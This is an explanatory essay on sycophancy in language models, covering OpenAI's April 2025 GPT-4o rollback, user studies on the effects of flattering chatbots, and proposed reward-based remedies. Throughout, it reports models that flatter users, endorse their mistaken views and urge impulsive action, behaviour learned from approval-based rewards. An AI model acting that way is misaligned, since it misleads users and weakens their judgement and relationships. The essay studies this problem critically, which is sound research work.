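On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

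A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

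OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the fault. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a launch even when user trials go well.

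OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward is the clearest public case of a company rewarding approval and getting flattery. The evidence is the company's early diagnosis rather than an experiment, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without that reward. The case doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general, since another reward in the same process had been limiting the flattery. The mistake was to assume that users' approval in a short trial showed that the model was good for them.

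### What a flattering model does to its users

Cheng and colleagues measured how common social sycophancy was and how it affected people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. These are the differences that the flattering version made on seven-point scales:

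| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. Developers who train on such ratings will reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

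The experiments have two important limits. Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with disapproving ones, without a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so those results show that flattery changed people's judgement but not that it made every judgement worse.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. The chatbots tested included a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the longest study, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. Those assigned the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social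 interactions than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

Another study by the same team, with 1,099 people, found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that the difference in effect between supportive and critical replies in the Reddit-style experiments overstates the effect of flattery alone.

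Flattery can also do harm without anyone noticing. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, the great majority of participants could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from an ordinary one, and they rated both as highly helpful. People can notice a strong difference when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others. A thumbs-up button records approval but does not measure whether users found a response sycophantic.

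### What people value in it

Many users want a supportive model. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In another of the team's studies, 391 people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice, so they had not simply mistaken kindness for useful advice.

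When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from people who had come to depend on it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of user discussions, including fears that constant validation would isolate people. Other users valued the same behaviour as accessible emotional support. Someone who is grieving may need comfort more than an argument, and feeling better after a conversation is a benefit, so it would be wrong to treat all of these users as victims of a training error.

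In principle, a model could comfort users while giving them an unwelcome verdict. When Cheng and colleagues made replies warmer and more human without changing the verdict, participants' views of who was right did not change significantly.

Training a model to sound warmer may also make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used supervised fine-tuning to make five models warmer, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. The example answers were supposed to change only in tone. The warm models made more errors on factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points.) The difference grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer. Three models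 trained on cold, concise answers did about as well as the originals or better, so the cause was probably warmth and not the extra training.

That study involved no users and no preference training. It shows that a developer who asks for a friendly manner may also get agreement. It doesn't show that this is unavoidable, because the researchers did not try adding examples of warm answers that correct the user.

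### Changing what earns the reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would keep RLHF from increasing sycophancy:

penalty = β × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the earlier example, the penalty equals 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. They did not train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then picking the best of several answers. Agreement is hard to detect reliably. A model trained with the penalty might learn to endorse a mistake by implication, which a detector could miss.

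Developers can also change which answers the reward model scores highly. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model was scoring, the model chose less sycophantic answers. Where an AI judge supplies the reward, the wording of its instructions matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with judges instructed either to stress or to play down values such as empathy and social harmony. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

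Changing the reward will not remove every cause of flattery. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points, without further training. A product that stores information about its users may therefore flatter them more than its developer's tests show.

Current sycophancy scores also depend heavily on the test. Of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, the finished SmolLM3 drops right answers least often, 42.6% of the time, but it sides with users' opinions 91.7% of the time. A developer who reports only one kind of sycophancy could easily miss another. All three models are small, so these figures are a poor guide to the largest commercial models.

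### Ratings after the outcome

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if users came to regret being flattered, but they may not. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the flattering chatbot continued to find it more helpful than other users found the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. If users learn nothing in the meantime, their later ratings can be as mistaken as their early ones.

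A better test would collect a second rating once the user knows the outcome, such as whether the code ran in production, the essay got a good mark or the apology was accepted. Researchers could train one reward model on people's immediate ratings and another on the same people's later ratings of the same answers. They would then tune two copies of one SFT model, one against each reward model, randomly assign new users to the copies, and measure both sycophancy and user outcomes. If the copy trained on later ratings flattered less and its users did better, approval could track benefit when people know the outcome before they rate. If both copies flattered equally, something other than the timing of the ratings would be causing the flattery.

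Such ratings would be slow to collect, and luck would affect them, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. Researchers would also have to follow up with everyone, because those who choose to come back may be the ones who enjoyed the flattery. Personal conflicts may have no clear outcome, but researchers could at least ask the other person in the dispute whether things had improved, since the model's advice was not tailored to please that person.
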